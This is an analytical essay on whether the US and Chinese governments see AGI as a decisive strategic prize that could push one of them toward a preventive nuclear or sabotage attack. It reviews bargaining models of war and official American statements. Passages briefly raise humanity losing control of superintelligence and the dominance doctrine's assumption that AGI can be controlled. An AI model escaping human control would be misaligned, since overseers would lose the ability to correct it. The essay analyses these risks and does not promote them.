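# Do the United States and China treat AGI as a decisive strategic prize?

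## What governments would have to believe for nuclear risk to peak before AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies closest to building it are American and Chinese, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Some analysts therefore argue for the peak hypothesis, the claim that the risk of nuclear war is highest during the approach to AGI because a government that expects AGI to give its rival permanent superiority may attack while it still can.

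The argument depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing expect AGI to do. Governments can go to war over a mistaken belief, so the argument doesn't require that AGI would actually give one country global dominance.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Definitions of AGI vary in how much they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, requires only human-level performance "across a broad spectrum of tasks". By a loose enough standard AGI is already here, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers say it is. Officials who call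 AGI "near" may therefore mean very different things. Official terms add to the ambiguity, since the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the writing about AGI as a prize is really about superintelligence, with AGI as the last step before it.

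The prize is called decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The lead must also last long enough that no rival can catch up. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe how AI is supposed to produce such a lead, a view they call the dominance doctrine. AI systems take over AI research, so that a small lead compounds. The leader then uses its better AI to develop weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks that can disable a rival's nuclear forces, and at some point it can neutralise everyone else with little loss to itself. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine assumes the builders of a superintelligence will be able to control it.

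### Why a state might attack early

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack forestalls an imminent assault. Writers on AI often confuse the two terms. War destroys things both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers, the commitment problem, is the standard explanation of preventive attack.

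A state can have reason to attack a rival that is about to grow much stronger, even if neither has misread the other. The rival can promise to go on behaving as it does now, and may mean it, but no court will enforce the promise, and once the rival is stronger it will gain by demanding more. The declining state foresees this and attacks, though it might gladly accept today's terms if they could last. On Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

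Germany in 1914 is the usual illustration. German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon claims only that this logic made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

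*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the pressure to fight becomes too great only when the shift in power is both large and rapid. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ, then a sufficiently patient state fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. A war that destroys a fifth of the stakes becomes attractive only if the rival's chances are about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no rise is big enough. The threshold is this high because the weakened state keeps some bargaining power after the shift, since fighting it would still harm the rival. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that remaining bargaining power.

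*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. No treaty signed beforehand could bind such a country, and the essay concludes that there is a significant risk of war in the lead-up. If the leading country could guarantee to share the proceeds, its rivals would have every reason to accept.

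The requirement that power shift quickly also explains why someone would expect nuclear risk to peak before AGI. A state loses nothing by delaying a war while its rival's power is steady. The pressure to attack builds when the shift is close but has not happened yet. Afterwards, either the rival has a decisive lead and attacking is hopeless, or AGI has turned out to be less than decisive and there is less to fight about.

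Nuclear risk may peak later than the peak hypothesis predicts. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they find that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Both findings remain in RAND's revised report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. If these findings are right, the risk is greatest when one country has AGI and a second is about to get it.

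Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason why the run-up to AGI might be dangerous. In her chapter of the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she calls the ambiguous interim before AGI the most dangerous moment because governments cannot see how far their rivals have got, assume the worst and miscalculate. On that account, the remedy is a faster and more open race. More openness would do little to solve a commitment problem. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s, which grew more certain that it could not accommodate Hitler as it learned what he wanted. A government that learned exactly how close its rival was to a decisive advantage might likewise be more inclined to strike.

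### How much belief an attack requires

Some arithmetic helps. Two states are dividing a prize. Today's stake is worth 1 and the whole of the future is worth *V*. A state that goes to war now wins everything with probability *p* and pays a cost *c*, so war is worth *p*(1 + *V*) − *c*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is all of today's stake, after which it expects a share *q* of the future. Waiting is worth at most 1 + *qV*. Even with that very generous offer on the table, the state attacks when

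(*p* − *q*)*V* > 1 − *p* + *c*

The left side is what the state loses by letting the balance shift, and the right side is what it gives up by fighting, which is the part of today's stake that it risks plus the cost of the war.

Let *V* = 9, which means the government values each period at nine tenths of the one before. Let *p* = 0.5, so an attack has an even chance of success. Let *b* be the probability the government assigns to the rival's AGI leaving it nothing, and suppose that otherwise it keeps half of the future, so that *q* = 0.5(1 − *b*). The left side is then 4.5*b*, and the government attacks when *b* exceeds (0.5 + *c*)/4.5. The last column below repeats the calculation for an attack with a 30% chance of success.

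| Cost of attacking (*c*) | Credence needed if *p* = 0.5 | Credence needed if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.56 | never attacks |
| 4 or more | never attacks | never attacks |

The whole prize, present and future, is worth 10, so a loss of 4 is two fifths of the total. The United States and China would plausibly each lose more than that in a nuclear exchange. A government would have to believe in the prize to attack, but that belief is not sufficient, because with losses that large and those odds, even a government certain of losing everything to its rival's AGI would do better to wait.

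Rather than choose a nuclear exchange, a government would take a smaller action and gamble that the other side would not escalate. If sabotaging a data centre causes a direct loss of 0.1 and carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.6, and a credence of about a quarter is enough to justify the sabotage. No credence is enough if the chance of escalation rises to 40%. This is why proposals to deter AGI projects by threatening sabotage, like the one that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises, require much less conviction than a nuclear war would. The peak hypothesis would most plausibly come true through a limited attack by a government that misjudged how the other side would respond.

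### The four beliefs

For the hypothesis to hold, a government able to start a nuclear war would have to believe four things:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first state to hold AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival may be first.
4. Stopping the rival is worth the risk of war.

The required beliefs compound. The example assumed that the rival was certain to get AGI next. If the government puts the chance of that at one half, the credence it needs doubles, from one third to two thirds when *c* = 1. The holder of a decisive advantage might also be lenient, so its advantage would not necessarily ruin everyone else. Someone who gives even odds that AGI is decisive, and even odds that a dominant rival would then take everything, has a *b* of only 0.25. That would justify an attack when *c* = 0.4 but not when *c* = 1.

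Experts do not agree on any of the four beliefs, so there is no reason to assume that officials do. On timing, the Kreps chapter assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The third belief also depends partly on timing, since a government that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to worry about who is ahead this year.

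Fearon, who developed the commitment-problem model, is also the best-known sceptic of the claim that AGI would be decisive. In a chapter for a volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test beforehand, against an opponent free to use decoys, randomise its movements and cut its systems off from networks. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. If Fearon is right, AGI is a smaller prize than the dominance doctrine implies. But Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a first strike could still frighten them even if it were technically infeasible.

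Governments would also have to believe that stopping a rival is worth a war. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state fighting a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in the balance. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

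Some evidence suggests that these beliefs would change behaviour. RAND found that the odds of preventive attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first (quoted in Clark 2025, in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*). That finding comes from analysis of scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) provides evidence closer to observed behaviour, from RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is only modest support for the theory, because people in a role-playing exercise bear no consequences.

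### How to weigh what officials say

Most of the evidence about official beliefs consists of words, and governments have many uses for words. Four checks help to sort them.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress, so it cannot commit a state the way a president or party leader can.

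Public statements about AGI may not reflect what governments believe. Officials address voters, investors and foreign rivals, and each audience gives them a reason to exaggerate or play down AGI's importance. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, similarly hid how firmly Germany backed Austria's plans, because openness would have lost him support among Social Democrats and turned British opinion against Germany.

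A speech that calls AI the key to national power is relevant to the peak hypothesis only if the speaker means AGI or superintelligence, or describes something equivalent. The speaker may instead be thinking of drones or factory software.

Another test of a government's belief is whether it has sent a costly signal, meaning an act so burdensome that the government would be unlikely to take it without holding that belief. The opposite is cheap talk, and Fearon shows how little it can achieve. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans had already decided to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect on them.

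How much a government spends on AI is weak evidence on its own that it sees AGI as a decisive strategic prize, because a government that expects only ordinary economic gains will also subsidise data centres. Burying those data centres under a mountain would be much stronger evidence, because doing so is very expensive and has no commercial benefit.

A government's silence is also hard to interpret. Japan had good reason to hide how well prepared it was before its 1904 war with Russia, and a government considering a preventive attack would be unlikely to announce it. A lack of alarming statements is therefore weaker evidence that no attack is being considered than a lack of alarming preparations, though even preparations can stay secret for a while.

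### Putin and the ruler of the world

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a remark often quoted in discussions of AI and power. Taken alone, it reads like a statement of the dominance doctrine by the head of a nuclear power.

The speaker easily passes the first check. The audience is less impressive, because Putin was giving a televised careers lesson for the start of the school year, which more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) shows him urging them to choose a profession early. The remark also did not single out AGI. As Meyer (2017) pointed out at the time in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Putin went on to say that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable"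 and that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the whole world as it shares its nuclear technology.

In the Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), Putin approved a national AI strategy to 2030 and ordered the government to provide for it in the budget. The draft budget set aside $54 million for 2021, $86 million for 2022 and $78 million for 2023, according to ICT.Moscow's *Almost $218 million will be spent on the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). A draft resolution translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provided 5.2 billion rubles of federal money over the same three years (about $68 million at the time) for research centres whose subjects included "strong" AI, which is something like AGI, along with trusted AI and ethics.

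Russian specialists recognized that this funding was small. The NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021) described Russia's industry as lagging behind other countries' and recommended three to five times as much research funding. For 2024, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced 5.2 billion rubles of federal money for AI development, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. That is close to the earlier plan's yearly average.

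These are civilian budget lines, so they would not include secret military work. Russia is also poorer than the United States or China and could not have matched either country's spending. But a government convinced that the winner in AI would rule the world could have spent more than $73 million a year. Putin's remark is decent evidence that he thought AI was important in 2017, but it barely supports the claim that the Russian state expected AGI to decide which countries dominate others.

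## The 2024 commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Putin spoke about AI in general, but in November 2024 the Commission (USCC) urged Congress to race for AGI specifically. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate each choose three of its 12 members. The commissioners can hold hearings and receive classified briefings, but their advice is not binding.

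### What the commissioners asked for

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners singled out as the most important. The first of the ten asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The second would end duty-free entry for online purchases worth less than $800.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The version on the USCC website has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The first phrase describes what most people mean by AGI, while the second is closer to superintelligence. Congress therefore could not tell from this definition what either country would have to build to win the race.

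To support the programme, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, which makes it hard for them to promise a company enough future business to justify a new data centre. The secretary of defence would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a manufacturer short of chips or transformers would have to serve the AGI project first.

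The commissioners named neither a budget nor a deadline. Their recommendation would make equal sense to someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2045, so it is poor evidence that they believed AGI was near, although people who want the government to start racing to build it presumably do believe that.

### The evidence in the report

The recommendation comes from the technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The commissioners begin by claiming that leadership in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will "tip the balance of power" towards the leading country and enrich it for decades.

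This falls short of decisive strategic advantage, because a country can tip the balance of power and still face rivals able to resist it or catch up. The claim also applies to all the key technologies at once. The commissioners found that China already had a sizable advantage at every stage of the battery supply chain, which worried them because it makes American carmakers dependent on Chinese suppliers. That dependence is a real problem, but it is far from world domination. The chapter's key findings don't mention AGI or include any reason it would be more decisive than batteries. The commissioners assumed that AGI was worth a national race and recommended one.

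The commission described a Chinese government determined to lead in AI, both for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles and faster decision-making. It also recalled China's earlier state technology projects, including the one that produced its atomic bomb in 1964. But it judged that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The United States and its partners had better chips, and the United States led in total computing power and in AI models. A country that is behind can still win, but these findings do little to support the third belief, that the rival may be first.

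For the chapter, the commissioners drew on a February 2024 hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), where commissioner Jacob Helberg gave an opening statement. When the report came out, Helberg explained the AGI recommendation to Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and added that "China is racing towards AGI".

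Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the American military. Companies like Palantir could expect to benefit from a large federal AI programme, though that doesn't make the claim insincere. Helberg's example of how government might help was rather modest. He suggested that officials could speed up permits for data centres, because energy is a bottleneck for training large models.

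### Was China racing?

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of Helberg's claim. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely reported finding only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections recommending that the United States build it. Lovely did not rule out that China was racing, but asked why solid evidence had been left out if there was any. Helberg did not reply to a request for comment.

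Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

Some of Lovely's other complaints are less important. The commissioners referred to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3", and described the company OpenAI as "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, but they don't show that the commissioners were wrong about Chinese intentions. Lovely also calls the proposal a "militarized race", which is a little strong for a plan made up of commercial contracts and a priority rating, although the commissioners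 encouraged that description by naming the plan after the project that built the atomic bomb.

The commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so the best reply to Lovely would be that the evidence is secret. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, justified it differently in an interview with Axios (2025). He recalled telling the other commissioners that they should assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China had pulled ahead.

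Kuiken's case rested on how little the United States might know. The argument has some merit, because an AI project is much harder to see from a satellite than a missile silo, and waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. But it would also justify racing China to any technology that China could develop in secret, and it cannot establish Helberg's claim that China was racing.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which surprised many people in Washington. The release gave Kuiken some support, because it was good evidence that a Chinese company could catch up quickly, and so for the third belief. But it revealed little about the aims of the Chinese state, which remain in dispute. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI (Chan 2026).

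Axios also asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks to confront along the way, but said most people would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. This answer takes for granted that whichever government builds AGI will control it, the same assumption Amadori and colleagues identified in the dominance doctrine.

### How much like the Manhattan Project?

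Kuiken defended the comparison by saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were "all contracts with industry". This is half right. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. But the army directed the work, the government owned the plants and what they produced, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

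The Commission's proposal was much more ordinary. Congress would openly fund private companies that were already trying to build AGI and would keep competing with each other. The recommendation did not call for putting the work under military command, or for the government to own the resulting systems or keep them secret. Kuiken told Axios that the commissioners had mostly left the details to the executive branch. The closest parallel to the Manhattan Project is the priority rating. Within days of taking over the bomb project in September 1942, General Leslie Groves obtained the power to give its orders the highest wartime priority.

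The two projects also differ in the measures taken or proposed against the rival. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and the Allies sabotaged and bombed a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for German nuclear research. They were already at war with Germany, so the attacks carried little risk of starting a new conflict. The commissioners proposed to beat China to AGI, and their measures against Chinese technology were export controls and restrictions on investment and imports. They did not suggest attacking or sabotaging a Chinese AI project, so the recommendation is not evidence for the fourth belief, that stopping a rival is worth the risk of war.

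They also didn't discuss how China would react to an American race for AGI. This is odd, because they warned in the report's introduction that Xi Jinping's concentration of power had raised the risk of miscalculation, and that probably nobody could now talk him out of actions that risked a catastrophic conflict. If they had thought AGI would let its owner dominate every rival, they should have worried that announcing a crash programme to build it might provoke him. The simplest explanation is that they thought AGI was a very important technology, but had not thought much about what it would mean for the loser.

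### What happened to the proposal

Axios reported in February 2025 that Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill, though it expected work on specific AI legislation to pick up. No public programme to acquire AGI followed. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, rather than a programme to build AGI. The White House has compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that programme came from the president, not Congress, and its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research rather than to acquire AGI.

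The Commission did not publicly repeat its call the following year. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and none of the public ones calls for an AGI programme. The eighth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and may include such a call.

In 2025, the commissioners made a similar case for quantum computing. They asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, and warned that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences", particularly because quantum computers might break the encryption that protects computer systems worldwide. They wrote that they "presumed" China was racing to build such machines and probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had made the same argument about AGI, but this time the commissioners openly called it a presumption. They also set a deadline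 and explained how the advantage would arise, which they had not done for AGI.

The quantum recommendation also mentioned AI, saying that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". A lasting lead in finding and targeting an enemy's forces would matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, so this claim is more relevant to the peak hypothesis than anything in the AGI recommendation. But the commissioners used similar language about robots and drones, warning that without immediate action the United States would lose an advantage that "may prove impossible to recover". Because the report describes several technologies this way, its warnings about any one of them deserve less weight.

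Another 2025 recommendation is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI would be decisive. The commissioners wanted Chinese customers to rent cloud access to powerful chips that were not already banned outright from export, instead of buying them. Renting is stricter than selling because the owner can monitor customers and cut them off, but it would still supply computing power to China, which was supposedly racing for AGI.

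By 2026 the Commission was mainly worried about diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts but focused on factories. It argued that Chinese open models take less computing power to deploy, so manufacturers can adopt them widely and collect data that China can use to build better industrial AI. Even successful limits on the chips used for training might therefore not stop China from gaining an advantage.

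Kuiken's priorities changed too. In August 2026 the Commission published a report on how China collects and sells data, and Kuiken told Reuters that its most important recommendation was for Congress to create a national data strategy. (The Shanghai news site Guancha, 观察者网, relayed the interview in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).) Kuiken was promoting that recommendation in the interview, which may partly explain the ranking. Still, someone who expected AGI to settle the contest between the two countries would be unlikely to rank a data strategy above it.

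USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, continued in the same direction. It has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished models. The report makes 30 recommendations, and none of the several AI recommendations described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) is about AGI. The commissioners wanted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to undergo independent security reviews before being used in the United States for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure.

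They also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging that American customers needed. A company could pass that test by showing that American customers had enough supply, regardless of what its Chinese customer planned to build.

### Who held these beliefs

All 12 commissioners voted for the 2024 report, but it also covered customs rules, biotechnology and Taiwan. A member who merely thought the AGI proposal was harmless could easily have voted for the whole report. The vote shows that no member objected strongly enough to withhold support, but it doesn't show that all 12 considered AGI a decisive prize.

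Kuiken and Helberg, the two commissioners whose personal views are clearest, both thought that being first mattered a great deal and that China might get there first. Helberg's view matters more now because he has since joined the State Department and led Pax Silica, its effort to build secure AI supply chains with allied countries. By July 2026, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Helberg believed that the United States could keep its lead in AI, and a government that expects to stay ahead has less reason to attack a rival.

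Chinese officials may have taken the 2024 proposal more seriously than Congress did. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by 观察者网, says Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in American policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder. If so, a public call for a Manhattan Project could have made Chinese leaders more worried about American intentions even though no money followed.

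## What American leaders and strategy documents say winning would bring

The Commission could only give advice, but presidents and their advisers can act on their beliefs about AGI. Since 2021 they have repeatedly promised to win in AI, usually without explaining what the winner gets.

Amadori and colleagues describe two alternatives to the dominance doctrine. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do and speeds up science and growth, but gives no country weapons that would let it prevail over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and nobody wins. Most of the statements they collect in favour of dominance come from company heads and independent writers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. American officials also often use the word "dominance", but they usually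 describe something closer to replacement, with military uses added.

### The documents before Trump's return

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body separate from the USCC, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. But the commissioners wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, and that competing in it was unlike the race to the moon. To convey its importance, they borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields".

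They wanted a lead that was modest by the standards of the dominance doctrine. In chips, they advised staying at least two generations ahead of China, a lead that a rival can close if the leader stops spending. They wrote briefly about more general AI, advising the government to watch for leaps in capability and make sure such systems stayed aligned with American goals and values. They also wanted Washington to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Beijing and Moscow.

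Schmidt later went much further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. The paper proposes that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Amadori and colleagues quote its suggestion that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. This suggestion fully expresses the second belief, but Schmidt and his co-authors were not writing for the government.

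President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, a month before the Commission asked for its Manhattan Project. The memorandum is about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, rather than AGI. Biden told agencies to adopt these models, help protect their developers from foreign spies, and test them for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons. He thought rivals might soon spend sums that American companies could not match without government support, which is a mild form of the third belief. He also warned that ceding America's technological edge would harm its security and foreign policy and weaken democratic norms abroad. A country can recover from all of these harms.

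Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University. He was particularly worried about adoption, and argued that a country with the best models could still lose if its competitors put theirs to use faster. This is hard to reconcile with the dominance doctrine, in which the country with the best models keeps extending its lead over everyone else.

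### What Biden's officials expected

Some officials had bolder expectations than the memorandum's cautious wording suggests. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems. Searching the memorandum for "AGI" would not have revealed his forecast, so counting a document's mentions of AGI is an unreliable way to find out what the people behind it think.

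Buchanan was less dramatic about what AGI would bring. He considered American leadership fundamental to national security, and his examples came from hacking and intelligence, where AI could find flaws in software or go through far more satellite images than human analysts can. Either ability would be a serious advantage in a conflict, but the United States would still have to take China's nuclear weapons into account.

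Sullivan sounded more alarmed. In September 2022 he said that in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead as it had before. Days before leaving office in January 2025, he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

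But Sullivan, who had coordinated American security policy for four years, was open to more than one view of the prize. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he and Tal Feldman treated three things as unknown: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy each breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. These questions are close to the first three beliefs, and Sullivan thought a sensible strategy had to allow for either answer to each.

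In a podcast interview in December 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen recalled Biden officials saying in private that two or three large companies would develop AI in close cooperation with the government, and that the state had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear age and could do the same again. If his account is accurate, some officials did think of AI as a technology on the scale of the atomic bomb. But Andreessen had by then endorsed Trump and was explaining why. His account is also about controlling AI within the United States, and doesn't cover what the officials thought would happen if China took the lead.

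### Trump's strategies

In a January 2025 executive order, Trump made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". In July, the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), introduced by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. It opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

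America's AI Action Plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its three signatories wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". To build that ecosystem, the plan proposes building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American chips, models and software to allies as a package. The signatories compared the contest to the space race, which the United States won in 1969, though the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for another two decades.

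Sacks and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan measured winning by market share, so the United States would be winning if most of the world's AI ran on American chips and models. In August 2025 Sacks also rejected the reasoning behind decisive strategic advantage, writing on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In those narratives, the leading model would improve itself and leave the others "in the dust", but he said the leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance.

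This is the clearest denial of the second belief by a senior American official, and Trump had put Sacks in charge of AI policy. But Sacks had a reason to play down the prize. He favoured exporting American chips widely, which would be reckless if a small difference in computing power could decide who dominates the world. Similar scores in 2025 also don't rule out someone pulling far ahead later, when AI does more of the research.

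Vice President JD Vance seems to have taken the dominance doctrine seriously as a possibility while expecting a more ordinary outcome. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In May, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government might have to pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and then Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Few senior officials have described losing in such extreme terms. But he put it as a question, in reply to a hypothetical, and in the same interview he expected AI to make workers more productive more often than it replaced them.

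The administration's National Security Strategy, published in December 2025, is closer to Sacks's view than to Vance's worst case. It sets a goal for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". It also lists AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that will decide the future of military power. Both passages group AI with other technologies, as the Commission's 2025 report did.

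Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon deals most directly with war. Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and started seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for planning and managing battles, and chatbots for the department's staff. He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", which suggests urgency. But he also told the department to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A military that expected one model to decide the balance of power would not plan to get it after the public did. Hegseth also expected the military AI race to continue for the foreseeable future, rather than end when one side wins, as it does under the dominance doctrine.

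The strongest official support for the third belief comes from the intelligence agencies, which judged in their *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. But a country can gain that position by selling its models around the world, and the military uses the agencies discussed were fairly ordinary, such as having language models write fake news and imitate people online. The public documents may leave out the most alarming judgments, since the agencies also brief presidents in secret and Biden's memorandum had a classified annex.

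### What Trump means by winning

Trump's remarks in 2026 sound closer to the dominance doctrine than his strategy documents do. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In Ireland on 13 September he said "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He repeated it to reporters on the flight home, at the United Nations nine days later, and in Washington in December.

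Taken literally, the slogan does not specify what the winner would gain, but journalists have filled that in. IANS introduced the July remark as a claim that the leading country would gain "a decisive global advantage". Innocent (2026) did the same with the UN speech in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, a headline that attributes the idea to Trump. In the passage Innocent quotes, Trump said that whoever wins is "the group that wins". Anyone who followed American policy through headlines would think the president had endorsed the second belief, when he had said something much vaguer.

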